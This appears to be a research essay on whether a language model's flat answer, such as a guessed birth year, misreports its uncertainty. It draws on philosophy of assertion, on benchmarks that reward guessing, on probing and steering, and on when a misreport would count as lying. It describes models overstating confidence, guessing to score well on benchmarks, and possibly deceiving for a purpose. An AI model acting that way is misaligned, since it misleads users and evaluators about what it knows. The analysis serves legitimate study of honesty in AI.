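In the running example, the user asked only for a birth year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. So the reply "1874" is a claim that the person was born in 1874, with no explicit statement of confidence. Whether it also conveys high confidence depends on what people are permitted to assert.

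Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, and Vollet's *Certainty and Assertion* argues that they should assert only what they are certain of. The oddness of saying "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" supports such views. If people should make flat statements only when they have knowledge or certainty, then a flat statement presents the speaker as having it, and premise 4 is true.

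Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject this view, which they acknowledge is the prevailing one. In one example, Claire has 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and each of 1,500 colleagues has one. Someone asks who will win, and a colleague replies, "It'll be Claire." The reply seems fine, although it has only a one in four chance of being true. In another example, which resembles the invented case, a game-show contestant has to say when the Seven Years' War started. The contestant admits to not knowing, the host insists on a guess, and the contestant says it started in 1760. Mandelkern and Dorst think people should say what they believe, but that belief can require little confidence.

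A person may also be fairly unsure of a claim and still state it flatly. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* discusses the evolutionary biologist Greger Larson, who wrote with colleagues that genomics and archaeology reveal a dual origin of dogs. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said a bold estimate would be 7 out of 10. It would be harsh to say the original statement misreported his confidence.

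In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) explain guessing as a trade-off between accuracy and informativity. For example, "1874" is more informative than "in the nineteenth century" but less likely to be correct. A model that gives the specific year might therefore be making a reasonable guess.

These cases don't fully carry over to the model. In the game show, everybody knows that the contestant is guessing. Mandelkern and Dorst themselves hold that the standards for assertion vary with context and tend to be low when people discuss the future. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birth year usually expects a fact rather than a best guess, and a model that answers only "1874" doesn't correct that expectation.

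The prompt can determine whether an answer implies knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and instructed to give a date only if it knew, so giving a date implied that it knew.

It is also unclear whether chatbots assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how the capacity for assertion develops. If chatbots only proto-assert, the norms of human assertion may apply to them less strictly, but their users can still draw false conclusions. Readers would probably disagree about how much confidence an answer without hedges conveys, since they differ substantially in how much uncertainty they perceive even in explicit hedges (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, 2025).

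So premise 4 is true when the prompt asks the model to answer only if it is confident, or when the user can reasonably expect the model to say when it is unsure, but it is not true of every unhedged sentence.

### Why the doubt goes unexpressed

A model might have doubts that affect its answers without having learned to put them into words. Premise 5 rules this out. The best support for the premise comes from a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, who argue that training and benchmarks reward guessing. Their explanation treats pretraining and post-training separately.

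The pretraining part compares generating text with judging it. Researchers can turn any base model into a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose they test it on a mixture, half of valid statements and half of random falsehoods. Then

err ≥ 2·err_v − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_v is the classifier's error rate, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. A person has 364 possible wrong birthdays for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the classifier misjudges 10 percent of the test statements, at least about 20 percent of the model's output will be false.

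Errors that arise this way don't appear to misreport the model's uncertainty, because its output probabilities don't separate the falsehoods from the truths. But the theorem covers only output probabilities, so the activations could still contain better information about which statements are true.

In their account of post-training, Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam, writing "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". When "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, guessing is always the better choice, however unsure the student is. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses on a scale, where "I don't know" may score lower than a flawed answer.

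Their later paper gives an example of how this affects model comparisons. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being right is then worth

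q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. With t = 0.25, a wrong answer costs a third of a point. Answering "1874" is worth 0.07 points if its chance of being right is 0.30, and −0.17 if it is 0.12. For a model that follows the rule exactly, varying t would therefore show which estimate it acts on. Actual models follow such thresholds only loosely, as GPT-4o did when Kumaran and colleagues varied its instructions.

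*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a similar argument about human feedback. If people reward answers that look knowledgeable, training will produce more of them. The paper cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians', although the study did not separately assess accuracy.

These incentives explain why a model would guess, but training would reward guessing just as much in a model with no estimate of its errors. Kalai's account therefore supports premise 5 only if the model has an estimate and can use it. The experiment with the stated scoring rule provides some evidence that it can, because changing only the instructions made the models abstain more.

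A trained habit can be misreporting even if the model never decides to hide anything, because an instrument can misreport without deciding to. If a fuel gauge's float measures the level correctly but its needle sticks at "full", the gauge misreports what the float has measured. If tapping the glass frees the needle, the gauge could have shown the right level all along. If the needle isn't connected to the float, the gauge never had a reading to report. A model that hedges under a different instruction resembles the gauge with the sticking needle.

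If a model never hedges, users who know this can't tell from an unhedged answer how confident the model is. They may read "1874" as a best guess, while others take it for a fact. A habit of not hedging is therefore misreporting when the model could have expressed its doubt and the user had reason to expect it to.

### Doubt that appears only after fine-tuning or steering

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train models to hedge by fine-tuning them on responses whose hedges match the model's confidence in each claim. If a model writes "possibly 1874" after such training, that would not show that it could have written this before.

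Fine-tuning can produce that hedge in at least three ways. It may teach the model to put an existing estimate into words. It may teach the model to combine separate pieces of information, such as the rarity of the name and the type of question, into an estimate it did not have. Or it may teach a superficial rule. Yona and colleagues warn that a model can learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions a rare entity, without using any information about its own state.

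They also point out that fixed training examples go out of date because what the model knows changes during training. If an example teaches the model to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have.

Hedging that appears after fine-tuning is weak evidence about what the earlier model could express, because fine-tuning changes the weights. It may have taught the model to express information that the model already had but couldn't express. Hedging that appears after a change of prompt is much better evidence, because the weights are the same. But the new prompt may lead the model to compute an estimate it would not otherwise have computed.

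Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but the researchers supply part of the activation. If adding a vector makes the model hedge, later layers can turn such an activation into a hedge, but the model may not have had a similar activation when it wrote "1874". Researchers could test this by finding the doubt signal at its natural strength in the original run and then changing only the prompt. If the model then hedges, and removing the signal stops the hedging, the doubt was probably present and available.

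Post-training tends to make output probabilities less calibrated, and it may also remove information about uncertainty. If the base model could distinguish good guesses from bad ones and the instruction-tuned model cannot, then it has no estimate to misreport, although its developers may be responsible for the loss.

### Four versions of the "1874" case

The same flat answer can be a sincere error or a misreport, depending on what the doubt does in the model.

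| Version | What experiments would show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt is decodable only | A probe gives 0.12, but changing the signal it reads changes neither the answer nor any report | Sincere error |
| The model uses the doubt in answering but not in reporting | Removing the doubt makes "1874" more probable, but no prompt produces a hedge or a low stated confidence | Sincere error |
| The doubt is reportable but left out | The model writes "1874", and states a confidence of about 12 percent when the user asks | Depends on what the prompt called for |
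| The stated confidence contradicts the doubt | The model states 90 percent, but the low estimate guides its other choices and other prompts bring it out | Misreport |

If the doubt can be decoded from the model's activations but the model doesn't use it when answering, the model has no estimate of 0.12 that its answer could contradict. The computation that produced the answer favoured "1874" over every other year, and the model answered "1874".

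If the doubt affects the answer but the model cannot report it, the model has something closer to an estimate. It may state a confidence of 90 percent while the doubt lowers the probability of "1874". This failure to report may mislead the user as much as a misreport would, but it isn't a misreport under the definition used here, because the model could not have expressed the estimate. The output probability may often be something the model cannot report. A value of 0.30 reflects how the model spread its probability over the possible years, but the model may not be able to describe that spread in words.

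The version in which the model leaves out a doubt it could have reported is the hardest to judge. The year itself is a sincere error, since "1874" is still the model's best guess. If the user had told the model to give a date only if it knew it, the answer would be a misreport, because it would imply knowledge that the model, by its own estimate, lacked. It would not be a misreport if the user had asked for a best guess. An ordinary question without either instruction falls between these cases. On a knowledge norm of assertion, the unhedged answer misreports the model's confidence, while on Mandelkern and Dorst's view it need not. The omission is at least misleading, since most chatbot users expect facts in reply to factual questions.

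When the stated confidence contradicts an estimate that the model can express, the dispute about flat answers no longer matters, because the user asked for a confidence and got the wrong one. But it is hard to show that the low estimate and the stated 90 percent are about the same thing. A model that states 90 percent and then declines to answer under a scoring rule may have a low estimate, or it may be cautious. The evidence would be stronger if the model's bets, abstentions and answers to reworded questions all implied a probability near 12 percent, and only the direct request for a confidence produced 90.

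### What lying would add

A misreport doesn't have to be a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination and reserves the word for cases in which the model knows the true answer and has an incentive, explicit or implicit, to say something false. It measures lying as

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent).

This formula takes the intent as given, so it can't show whether a model that answers "1874" intends to deceive.

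By this standard, the model can't lie about the year if it doesn't know the true one. It could still lie about its confidence by stating 90 percent when its own estimate was 12 percent, but only if it aimed to create a false impression. Training that rewards confident wording can produce the "90 percent" without that aim. The title of *The Polite Liar* therefore suggests something that an argument about rewards can't establish, which is that the model lies.

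To show that the model misreports its confidence for a purpose, researchers would have to look at how the misreport varies. They could keep the question the same and change whether overstating confidence helps the model achieve something, such as passing a test or keeping a user's trust. If the stated confidence rose only when overstating it helped, while the underlying estimate stayed at 0.12, lying would be a plausible explanation. If the model stated 90 percent in every setting, habit would be a better explanation.

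*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why even this test could mislead. Whether a behaviour is strategic deception depends on what the model believes, and those beliefs can easily change with context. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A prompt that rewards exaggeration might therefore lower the model's doubt, or lead it to play a confident character, without giving it any aim to deceive the user.
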